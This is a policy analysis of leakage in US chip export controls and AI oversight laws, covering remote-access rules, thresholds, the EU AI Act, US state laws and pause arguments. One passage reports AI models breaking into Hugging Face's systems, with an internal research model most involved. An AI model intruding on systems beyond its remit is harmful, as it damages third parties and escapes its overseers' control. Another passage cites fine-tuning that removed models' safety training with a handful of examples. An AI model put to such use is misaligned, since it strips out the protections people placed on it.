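- **Data centres.** Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are for a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP.
- **Five more countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.
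- **Foundries.** Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls.
- **The AI Diffusion Rule.** BIS formally withdrew this worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, which it had never enforced.

BIS will review applications for data-centre licences case by case, so the rule does not ban rental. Compute that Chinese companies rent under a licence will count as covered supply, like the legal purchases in the worked estimate. The rule's effect will therefore depend as much on how many licences BIS grants as on how the rule is worded.

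### Possession or use

A rule on possession applies to whoever receives the chip. It is fairly easy to check because sales records and customs forms usually name the recipient, but it doesn't cover rental. BIS deliberately took this approach for years. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a grid or cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS also took the view that a company could let foreigners run a program on its American server without exporting anything, as long as they could not download it.

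Licence conditions, such as the customer screening in the H200 policy, narrow the gap only for buyers who need a licence.

The November rule goes further by making the licence requirement depend on what a data centre will do with a chip. BIS kept the control on the chip itself and did not declare that renting it out is an export. Suppose a Japanese company bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 without needing a licence and has served only Japanese customers since. It would need a licence before renting 2,000 of them to a Shanghai company in 2027, although no chip would move. Morrison Foerster explains that this duty falls on whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. They also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American content.

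The main weakness is that the duty depends on knowledge. The rule covers indirect access, such as capacity that a Chinese company rents through a reseller, but the data centre's operator has to find out who the reseller's customers are, so BIS requires "robust due diligence". An operator that asks few questions risks a penalty, but the compute reaches the user in the meantime.

The rule also doesn't cover the models trained with the compute. BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. A Chinese company now needs a licensed supplier to rent a large cluster abroad, but the compute rules don't stop it from using a model that someone else trained on one.

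### The chip's location or the customer's owner

The controls of October 2022 depended mainly on where a chip was going. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), exporters have also needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company itself is located. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* gives the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider in a country to which exports would not otherwise need a licence.

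The November 2026 rule applies the same test to the data centre's customers. The table shows which arrangements each test covers on its own.

| Arrangement | Is the chip going to China? (2022) | Is the buyer Chinese-owned? (2023) | Are the data centre's customers Chinese-owned? (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A German company runs its own data centre in Shanghai | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
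| A Beijing developer's subsidiary buys chips for use in Singapore | Not covered | Covered | Covered above the threshold |
| A Malaysian company buys chips and rents them to a Beijing developer | Not covered | Not covered | Covered above the threshold |
| An American company rents chips in Virginia to a Beijing developer | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

No single test covers every row, so BIS uses all three together. The tests are easy to confuse. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the new restrictions as applying to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, but the licence requirement depends on where the customers are headquartered.

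An ownership test also has gaps. A company headquartered in Singapore with no parent company appears to pass the headquarters test even if a founder in Shanghai owns most of it, because a person is not a parent company. BIS does tell data centres to look for direct or indirect "ownership or control" by persons in China, which is broader than the wording of the licence requirement and would reveal the founder's stake. It is less clear whether the operator would then need a licence. An ownership test can also cover more than a regulator intends, such as a European carmaker with a Chinese parent.

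Later rules can also cast doubt on an ownership test. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that requirement, exporters could not be sure that the older test still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. The non-enforcement policy covered only the licences that depended on a chip's destination. In the meantime, some Chinese-owned companies abroad may have bought chips from sellers who believed the test no longer applied, though there is no public count. A regulator that expects a broad rule to be controversial should keep the narrower test in a separate provision that would still apply if the broad rule were dropped.

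In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. BIS suspended the rule after trade talks with China. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) notes that China had suspended its own limits on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. A government may give up coverage in trade talks for reasons unrelated to leakage.

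### A worldwide rule or a list of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule is the main example of worldwide coverage. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers and places. Exporters would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

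For countries that were neither close US partners nor under an arms embargo, the rule set an allocation of 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 H100s, through 2027. In its answers to exporters' questions, BIS explained how it would count chips against this cap:

- If an ordinary company got a licence, its chips would count against the allocation of the country where it installed them.
- A "national validated end user", meaning a company that BIS had approved for one country, would have its own allocation there.
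- Chips for a "universal validated end user", approved for many countries, would not count against any country's allocation.

Companies with universal approval faced a different limit. Those from partner countries could not place more than 25% of their AI computing power outside those countries, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

The large advantage of a cap over the tests described above is that it limits the compute in a country whoever the final customer is, so officials need to count chips but not trace every user. ByteDance's largest planned cluster with Oracle, at roughly 600,000 H100e, would be 12 times a country's allocation. But it could still have gone ahead if Oracle had obtained universal approval, so the conditions attached to approval would have mattered more than the cap for the largest projects.

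A cap also restricts customers who pose no risk. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, told BIS that the rule was poorly calibrated and that officials had written it without formally consulting the industry. BIS had said the rule would address only the starkest risks and leave most AI technology unaffected, which SIA called "simply incorrect". BIS dropped the rule in the month compliance was due to begin, so nobody knows how much compute would have leaked under it.

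The November 2026 rule uses a list instead. It names five countries that BIS says have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Morrison Foerster points out that the full list is longer, because the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for countries that the United States considers a national security or missile technology concern.

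A list puts less burden on everyone outside it, but it encourages relocation, as the tax treaties did when deposits moved to havens that had not signed. Suppose denied developers can rent in two groups of countries, those the regulator plans to list and the others. Multiplying each group's share of supply by its elasticity gives 0.3 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. With a demand elasticity of 0.6, the supply-and-demand formula gives leakage of 0.4/1.0, or 40%. If the list closes the first group completely, leakage falls to 0.1/0.7, or 14%. But if companies then build data centres in the unlisted countries until their figure also reaches 0.3, leakage rises to 0.3/0.9, or 33%.

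The data-centre licence should limit this, because it applies in every foreign country. Tencent's Japanese provider needs one, although Japan is not on the list. An exporter selling to a Malaysian-owned company must always apply to BIS, but an exporter selling to a Japanese one must apply only if it knows that Chinese companies will use the chips. In unlisted countries, the exporter therefore makes the first judgement, and the rule depends most on its checks.

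### The size of the threshold

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 300 of the newer B200s. That hardware would cost $12–19 million at the manufacturer's prices implied by the smuggling cases. The table compares the threshold with other limits BIS has set.

| Rule | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP supplied to Chinese-headquartered customers by a data centre or group of linked data centres | 760 |
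| AI Diffusion Rule, exception for small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, country allocation | 790 million TPP per country through 2027 | 50,000 |
| H200 policy, January 2026 | Shipments to China of no more than half the number shipped to US customers | Grows with US sales |

The limit on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, is relative, so it adjusts automatically as the market grows. The other three limits are fixed quantities.

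The threshold of 12 million TPP applies to the compute a data centre supplies to Chinese-headquartered customers, not to its total size. A site with 100,000 chips can rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence. The rule is less clear when ten Chinese companies rent 500 each, because BIS refers to compute for "an entity" in one part of its explanation and for "companies" in another. If operators add the customers together, the total of 5,000 H100s is well over the threshold, but if they count each customer separately, none of the ten needs a licensed supplier.

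A cluster of 760 H100s is small by 2026 standards. It would need about five months to supply the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia, the smaller of the two documented rental deals described earlier, was more than seven times the threshold.

#### What a threshold lets through

Thresholds work well when a few large customers account for most of the activity, as with the EU's carbon border charge, which exempts small importers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 211 Chinese companies rent a total of 140,000 H100e abroad, each from a different data centre. One rents 50,000, ten rent 3,000 each and 200 rent 300 each. A threshold of 760 H100e covers only 11 of the companies but 80,000 H100e, or 57% of the compute.

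Those proportions hold only while customers keep the same arrangements. If the threshold applies to each site separately, a customer can use up to 760 H100e at every site without a licence. If each of the 775 foreign projects in Richardson and colleagues' catalogue supplied Chinese customers with 760 H100e, the total would be 589,000 H100e, more than half of ChinaTalk's median for all rented compute. Actual leakage this way should be far lower, because many of these sites are not cloud data centres with chips to spare, and renting from hundreds of providers would be slow and expensive.

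BIS reduced this gap by counting linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The table shows how three designs would treat a customer that rents 2,100 H100e in total.

| Arrangement | Threshold for each site | Sum of linked sites | Sum of everything the customer rents |
|---|---|---|---|
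| One site supplies 2,100 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Three linked sites supply 700 each | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Three unlinked sites of one company supply 700 each | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Three separate companies supply 700 each | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The rule uses the middle design, which suits a rule aimed mainly at training because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly. Fifty unlinked sites with 700 H100e each could not easily train one large model, but their combined 35,000 H100e could serve users or run many small experiments. The last design would cover such sites too, but no provider knows what its customers rent elsewhere, so a regulator would have to collect the figures from every provider.

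There will probably be disputes over which sites count as linked, since most cloud companies connect their data centres in some way. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might treat them as one, and to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers. This could be genuine compliance, or it could reduce the counted total while the customer keeps the same compute.

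#### Capacity and time

TPP measures speed, not work done. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for one day is over the threshold and gets 24,000 chip-hours. A customer that rents 700 for three years is under it and gets more than 18 million. A limit in H100e-hours would treat the second customer as the larger one, which makes more sense for a denial rule. But it would be harder for exporters to apply, because they must decide about a licence before anyone has used the chips.

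A fixed threshold also shrinks relative to the largest clusters. In March 2025, 760 H100s was about 0.4% of the chips in the largest cluster. If the leading clusters have kept doubling in performance every nine months, that share is now less than 0.1%. Developers may also get more from each chip as their methods improve, so the threshold is not necessarily becoming too strict. A regulator has to review the threshold every year or two with both trends in mind.

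### Exempt uses and buyers

The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. Some of the exempted compute also isn't leakage, since ByteDance would rent it for TikTok even without the controls.

But the exemption depends on what the chips are used for, and a chip that runs a recommender can also train a language model. An operator would have to monitor the work, which most cloud providers avoid, or rely on the customer's word. If ByteDance's planned cluster of roughly 600,000 H100e were exempt and the company used just 1% of it for something else, that would be 6,000 H100e, about eight times the threshold. A regulator could limit the exemption to a stated quantity, based on how much a company's recommenders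 need, or require the operator to keep exempt work on separate machines.

American-owned buyers in the five listed countries are also exempt from the country licence if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The company that exports or transfers the chips files the reports, according to Morrison Foerster. They could become a useful record of how much compute is going to these countries, although they cover only the exempt sales and do not by themselves show who uses the chips.

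This exemption could be large, because American companies operate almost half of foreign data-centre projects by investment value, though their share in the five countries may differ. It rests on the view that American companies are less likely to divert chips and easier to punish if they do. The charges against Supermicro's co-founder are a reason to doubt that an American headquarters guarantees that a company won't divert chips. The rule on remote access still covers American-owned data centres, so Oracle needs a licence to give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia, unless the recommender exemption applies.

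### Chip factories as a point of control

A rule that covers only finished chips misses a company that has a foundry make its own chips, as Huawei appears to have done through Sophgo. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) already required foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip was restricted.

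The November rule keeps that presumption and removes some of the ways to overcome it. The change affects designers that BIS has not approved or authorised, depending on where they are located or where their ultimate parent is headquartered. For example, a chip designer in one of the newly listed countries will find it harder to have an advanced chip made without a licence. This closes a gap that the five-country list would have opened, because a company in Malaysia that could no longer buy Nvidia chips freely might have had its own chips made in Taiwan.

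BIS also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to chips made abroad with American technology. Without it, a restriction on American exporters would not reach chips shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to a customer in Asia. But the rule also delays honest designers in the affected countries, even if their chips are for phones or cars.

### Clouds inside the United States

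The rule probably does not cover data centres inside the United States. The licence requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and "in-country" transfers of chips, and in the export regulations an in-country transfer means a change of user or use within a foreign country. A sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. BIS's summary also refers to "overseas data centers", and in its press release BIS (2026) gave the aim as stopping circumvention through data centres in third countries. However, BIS uses the phrase "wherever located" in its explanation of the data-centre licence, which could suggest that domestic data centres are covered.

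A rule that restricts only compute rented abroad leaves out the largest national pool, which is in the United States. Chinese companies have probably avoided renting there for fear of US intelligence collection, but that fear will carry less weight if renting elsewhere requires a licence. The rule could therefore move these customers to data centres in the United States.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the government extend export controls to remote access. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the bill in 2025. He told Congress that physical export controls did not prevent China from using American technology through the cloud. The bill had passed the House by mid-November 2026, and the Senate was considering several other bills on chip exports, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

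The Act would mainly add power over the service itself, so BIS could require a licence for a cloud contract even when nobody exports or transfers a chip. This would let its rules cover American data centres. It would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for regulating rental abroad. The Act itself would not set a threshold or specify which customers to refuse, so its effect on leakage would depend on the rules BIS wrote under it.

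### Legal objections and the open comment period

BIS issued the 132-page rule without first publishing a draft for comment, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. CyberScoop notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. SIA had made a similar complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule. There is a good argument for speed, because Chinese companies were already trying to reserve capacity before any new restrictions, and a published draft would have given them months to do so. But skipping the draft meant that nobody outside government could test the definitions before they took effect.

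Morrison Foerster's more specific objection is to BIS's account of whether past rentals were lawful. The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 are the obvious evidence against that account, since a data-centre operator who read them could reasonably have concluded that renting out computing power was lawful. They are weaker evidence where someone built a cluster entirely for one Chinese customer, since its chips were arguably "for" that customer.

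BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS will have to interpret and enforce definitions that others drafted, though the unusual authorship has no obvious bearing on whether the rule is lawful.

Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment in particular on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. Data centres that were already supplying significant compute to Chinese companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, so they may have to apply before BIS has answered any of the comments.

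BIS says an operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but a weaker one to an operator that already has all the chips it wants and a five-year contract with a Chinese customer. The compute most likely to stay available without a licence is therefore in data centres that have finished growing. A regulator would need to know how many such data centres exist to predict the deadline's effect.

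Nobody has measured the rule's effect on rented compute. Reports of operators trying to sell their chips show that companies expect the rule to matter, but they give no quantities. Any fall in rentals before the February deadline will be hard to separate from the effects of the rush to reserve capacity in early November.

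## Rules on AI developers and training runs

An oversight rule leaks when a developer trains its models, or bases itself, in a place where the duties don't apply, whereas chip controls leak when users denied chips find compute elsewhere. How easily a developer can avoid the duties this way depends on what makes the law apply to it.

### Where a model is trained and where it is sold

A law can apply to training that takes place in a country, or to models that companies sell or use there. The table shows how each version would treat a French developer if the EU had to choose between them.

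| The developer's choice | Rule on training in the EU | Rule on models offered in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Trains in Paris, sells in the EU | Covered | Covered |
| Trains in Abu Dhabi, sells in the EU | Not covered | Covered |
| Trains in Paris, sells only outside the EU | Covered | Not covered |
| Trains in Abu Dhabi, sells only outside the EU | Not covered | Not covered |

A rule that applies where training takes place gives developers a reason to leave, since they can easily rent a cluster abroad. A rule that applies where the model is sold removes that reason, because a developer that moves its training but keeps its European customers owes the same duties as before. However, a rule that starts at the point of sale may come too late to prevent a theft of the weights or an accident inside the company, whereas a regulator with power over training can check security during the run.

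### How the EU AI Act reaches models trained abroad

Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are established. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include, as ways of placing a model on the market, selling access through a cloud service, building the model into a chatbot, and uploading it to a public site for download in the EU. A foreign provider normally has to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there.

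The guidelines also cover models that reach the EU indirectly. Suppose a Californian developer supplies its model only to a company in Brazil, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Spain. The Commission would treat the Californian developer as the model's provider unless the developer had clearly ruled out use in the EU, in which case the Brazilian company would become the provider. Either way, one of them owes the provider's duties, although the Brazilian company may know little about the model's training. This is the Commission's reading, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

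Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The fine gives the law some force abroad, because a company with $10 billion in turnover could owe $300 million no matter how little of that turnover came from Europe.

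The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most powerful models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests are evidence that enforcement has begun, but not that foreign developers are complying.

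### The presumption at 10^25 operations

The heaviest duties fall on models with "systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines let a developer estimate the total from its hardware:

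C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the average share of that peak they achieve. For an H100, the guidelines use an H of 989 trillion operations a second and a U of 50%. One H100 therefore does about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, and 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million H100-hours.

The presumption works in stages:

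1. The developer estimates the total before the main training run starts.
2. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is under, the developer keeps checking as training goes on.
3. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply while the Commission decides.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

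The guidelines accept estimates within a 30% margin of error. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used as many as 10.4 × 10^24, so a model slightly over the threshold may go undetected. The Commission's power to designate models matters more for leakage than this margin does, because it is the only part of the scheme that can cover a powerful model trained with little compute.

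### State laws and bills in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The table compares the California and New York laws with the EU law.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
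|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Link to the place | Offering the model in the EU | None stated; the developer has trained a frontier model or begun to | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Who has most of the duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
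| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The state's revenue test creates a separate gap. Under the definitions in Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a foreign start-up with $100 million in revenue would avoid most of the duties even if it trained a model with 10^27 operations.

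As written, New York's law has a narrower territorial scope than California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this could protect it from a court challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can burden interstate trade. California's broader wording covers more developers but is more exposed to such a challenge.

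Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that it follows the other two. The law adds yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices, as Edinger (2026) describes in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. An audit depends on access to the company, so the requirement will be easier to enforce against a developer with offices in the United States than against one in Hangzhou.

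Congress has not passed an equivalent. In December 2026 the news site Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three main proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Such a power could keep a foreign model off the US market but could not stop its training. How much further the bills would reach depends on the duty:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That could cover a Chinese developer's launch in the United States, if the final text defines release broadly enough.
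- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Foreign companies without American operations would be largely out of reach of both measures. The draft would also make developers liable for harm to third parties, which matters to a foreign company only if it has assets that a US court can seize.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would give developers little reason to move.

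### Market access as a border adjustment

The AI Act resembles a carbon border adjustment because it applies the same obligations to a model trained in Texas as to one trained in Paris. The lawyer Abbamonte calls this a "market entry requirement", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*.

Europe's AI rules should work better than its carbon border rules in one respect. A steelmaker can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, but an AI developer usually sells copies of the same model everywhere. If Europe's rules lead the developer to test that model more thoroughly or guard its weights more closely, customers in other countries benefit too. However, the developer could still offer Europe an older or more limited model and keep its strongest one for other markets.

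The parallel is weaker for duties that concern how a developer made the model. A regulator can test a finished model, but it can't tell from the model whether training abroad respected European copyright. The Wolters Kluwer article expresses doubt that selling a model in Europe is enough to extend EU copyright law to training done elsewhere.

#### Weights that anyone can download

Customs officers can hold a shipment of steel until the importer pays, while anyone can download model weights from a public website without going through customs. The AI Act still applies to models released this way, and its exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk. But a developer with no business in Europe may ignore a fine, and a recall cannot delete the copies that people have already made.

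Changes made after release are even harder to cover. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third is nearly 1.9 million H100-hours. Removing a model's safeguards takes almost no compute. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of both an open and a closed model with as few as ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20 for the closed one.

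Gomes concludes that restricting open models could push users towards channels with less supervision. This is plausible, but most of the evidence cited for displacement is about smuggled chips and employees using banned chatbots at work, not about what happens when a government restricts the release of weights.

#### Models used only inside a company

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. A rule that applies only once a model goes on sale would do little about such an incident. OpenAI also had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

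It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a company's internal use of its own models. The Act exempts models that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, and most development work before a model reaches the market. But the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its main training run. It also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service the company sells.

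Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that internal use falls under the Act unless its only purpose is research. One argument relies on the Act's reference to a company's "own use in the Union", which would fit a system that OpenAI's staff use in Dublin better than one they use only in San Francisco. California's law avoids this problem by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

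#### Models never offered in the regulated market

Europe's rules also don't bind a developer that never sells there, although a cyberattack or a pathogen designed with its model could still reach Europe. How many developers stay away depends on what the market is worth to them. A developer that earns $2 billion a year in the EU would almost certainly stay if compliance cost $50 million. A developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe gives up very little by leaving. The rules therefore have the most influence over large commercial companies and the least over developers with no European income, who may also have done less testing.

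### What a compute threshold misses

A lower threshold covers and burdens more developers. The table shows how long 10,000 H100s would take to reach each threshold under the Commission's formula. The two lowest prohibition and monitoring thresholds come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which proposes an international halt.

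| Operations | Where it applies | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Proposed halt: training needs approval and monitoring | 34 minutes |
| 10^23 | EU: sign that a model is general-purpose | 5.6 hours |
| 10^24 | Proposed halt: larger runs prohibited | 2.3 days |
| 10^25 | EU: presumption of systemic risk | 23 days |
| 10^26 | California and New York | 234 days |

DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3. If its chips are treated as H100s, that is about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the American one. Scher and colleagues give similar figures for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), and describe both as near-frontier models in 2025. Because training methods keep improving, the models that fall below a fixed threshold get stronger each year, even as larger training budgets bring more models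 above it.

A threshold on training counts operations wherever they take place, so splitting a run between data centres does not change the total, as it can under the chip rule's threshold. Splitting a run does make it harder for an outsider to notice. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres at once. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a much smaller model whose reinforcement learning used computers around the world.

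**Compute used after training.** A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, and none of the thresholds count that compute. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a version of OpenAI's o3 on a set of reasoning puzzles. The model scored 76% with a limited amount of compute and 88% with 172 times as much. Its training was the same in both cases, so a training threshold would treat them identically.

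In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Under the EU guidelines, the smaller model's compute total excludes the compute used to train the larger model but includes the compute used to generate private training data. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 operations on a large model, 10^24 on producing examples with it and 3 × 10^24 on training a small model with those examples. The small model's total is 4 × 10^24, which is enough for the EU to treat it as a general-purpose model but below the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk and the American threshold of 10^26. A foreign competitor that buys the examples through ordinary access to the large model gets some of the benefit of that model's training without taking on the heavier duties that apply to it.

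According to JD Supra, the version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. The final version, signed in March 2026, left them out. Distillation can cost far less than $5 million in any case. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing open model on 1,000 examples with reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The test was narrow and the open model was already capable, so the result is not evidence that distillation can reproduce a leading model's full range of abilities.

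The Commission planned to review its compute threshold in 2026 but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). For limiting leakage, the criteria seem to deserve the higher priority. A lower threshold would catch more large training runs, but covering distilled models and long-running answers would require a test of what a model can do.

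### The leakage objection to slowing down alone

Some people want governments to slow the development of more powerful AI, not only supervise it. The usual objection is that if one country slows down, others will build the dangerous models anyway.

Suppose American developers would reach some dangerous capability in 24 months and their nearest foreign rival is six months behind. If the United States pauses for two years, the rival still reaches the capability in month 30. The 24-month pause delays it by only six months, so 75% of the pause has leaked. In general, even a very long pause can't delay a capability by more than the lead of the country that pauses. The pause might also speed up the rival, because American companies would buy fewer chips and rent out some of the ones they had, which would make compute cheaper for everyone else. And the first country to reach the capability would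 be one that chose not to pause, which might have weaker safeguards and be less willing to negotiate.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour a halt, accept most of this. They estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

One reply is that leakage does not shorten the delay from a pause shorter than the lead over rivals. With a six-month lead, a three-month pause to test a model would delay the capability by the full three months. Choosing such a pause requires knowing the lead, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how to measure it as an open research question. Kimi K3's benchmark scores in July 2026 suggest that the lead may now be shorter than six months. But if rivals rely on distilling American models and copying published methods, an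 American pause would slow them too, and the delay would be longer than the lead implies.

A second reply is to pause together. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and put any group of more than 16 H100e in monitored facilities. They think an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years, until the next developer caught up. They also acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such a coalition. Each side would also need to be able to verify what the other was doing. Companies face a similar coordination problem on a smaller scale. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and asked for an exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety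 (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*).

Chip controls are a third reply, since a rival with less compute takes longer to catch up. The worked estimate of the US controls suggests that Chinese companies have about half the foreign compute they would otherwise have had, so the controls probably lengthen the lead somewhat. But they can't prevent a single large training run. If 5% of China's estimated 2.8 million H100e were in one cluster and performed like H100s, the cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 17 days. The compute shortage does more to limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many users they can serve.

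These replies answer different versions of the objection. The objection is strong against a long pause by one country that has a small lead and does not restrict chip sales. It is much weaker against a short pause, or against testing and security requirements that delay each model by a few weeks.

### Threats to leave and actual moves

Developers have often warned that regulation would drive them away. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody could test the prediction.

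Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. The code is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, so Meta still had to meet the Act's duties, and it did not withdraw from the market.

Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its next models for images and text in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and its licence that September excluded companies based there. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU the same year, citing competition law. Meta's dispute was mainly about privacy law and Apple's about competition, so neither is evidence of a response to training thresholds. Both companies released the products elsewhere. For an oversight rule, a withheld model counts as leakage if the developer builds it anyway and releases it in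 places with weaker rules.

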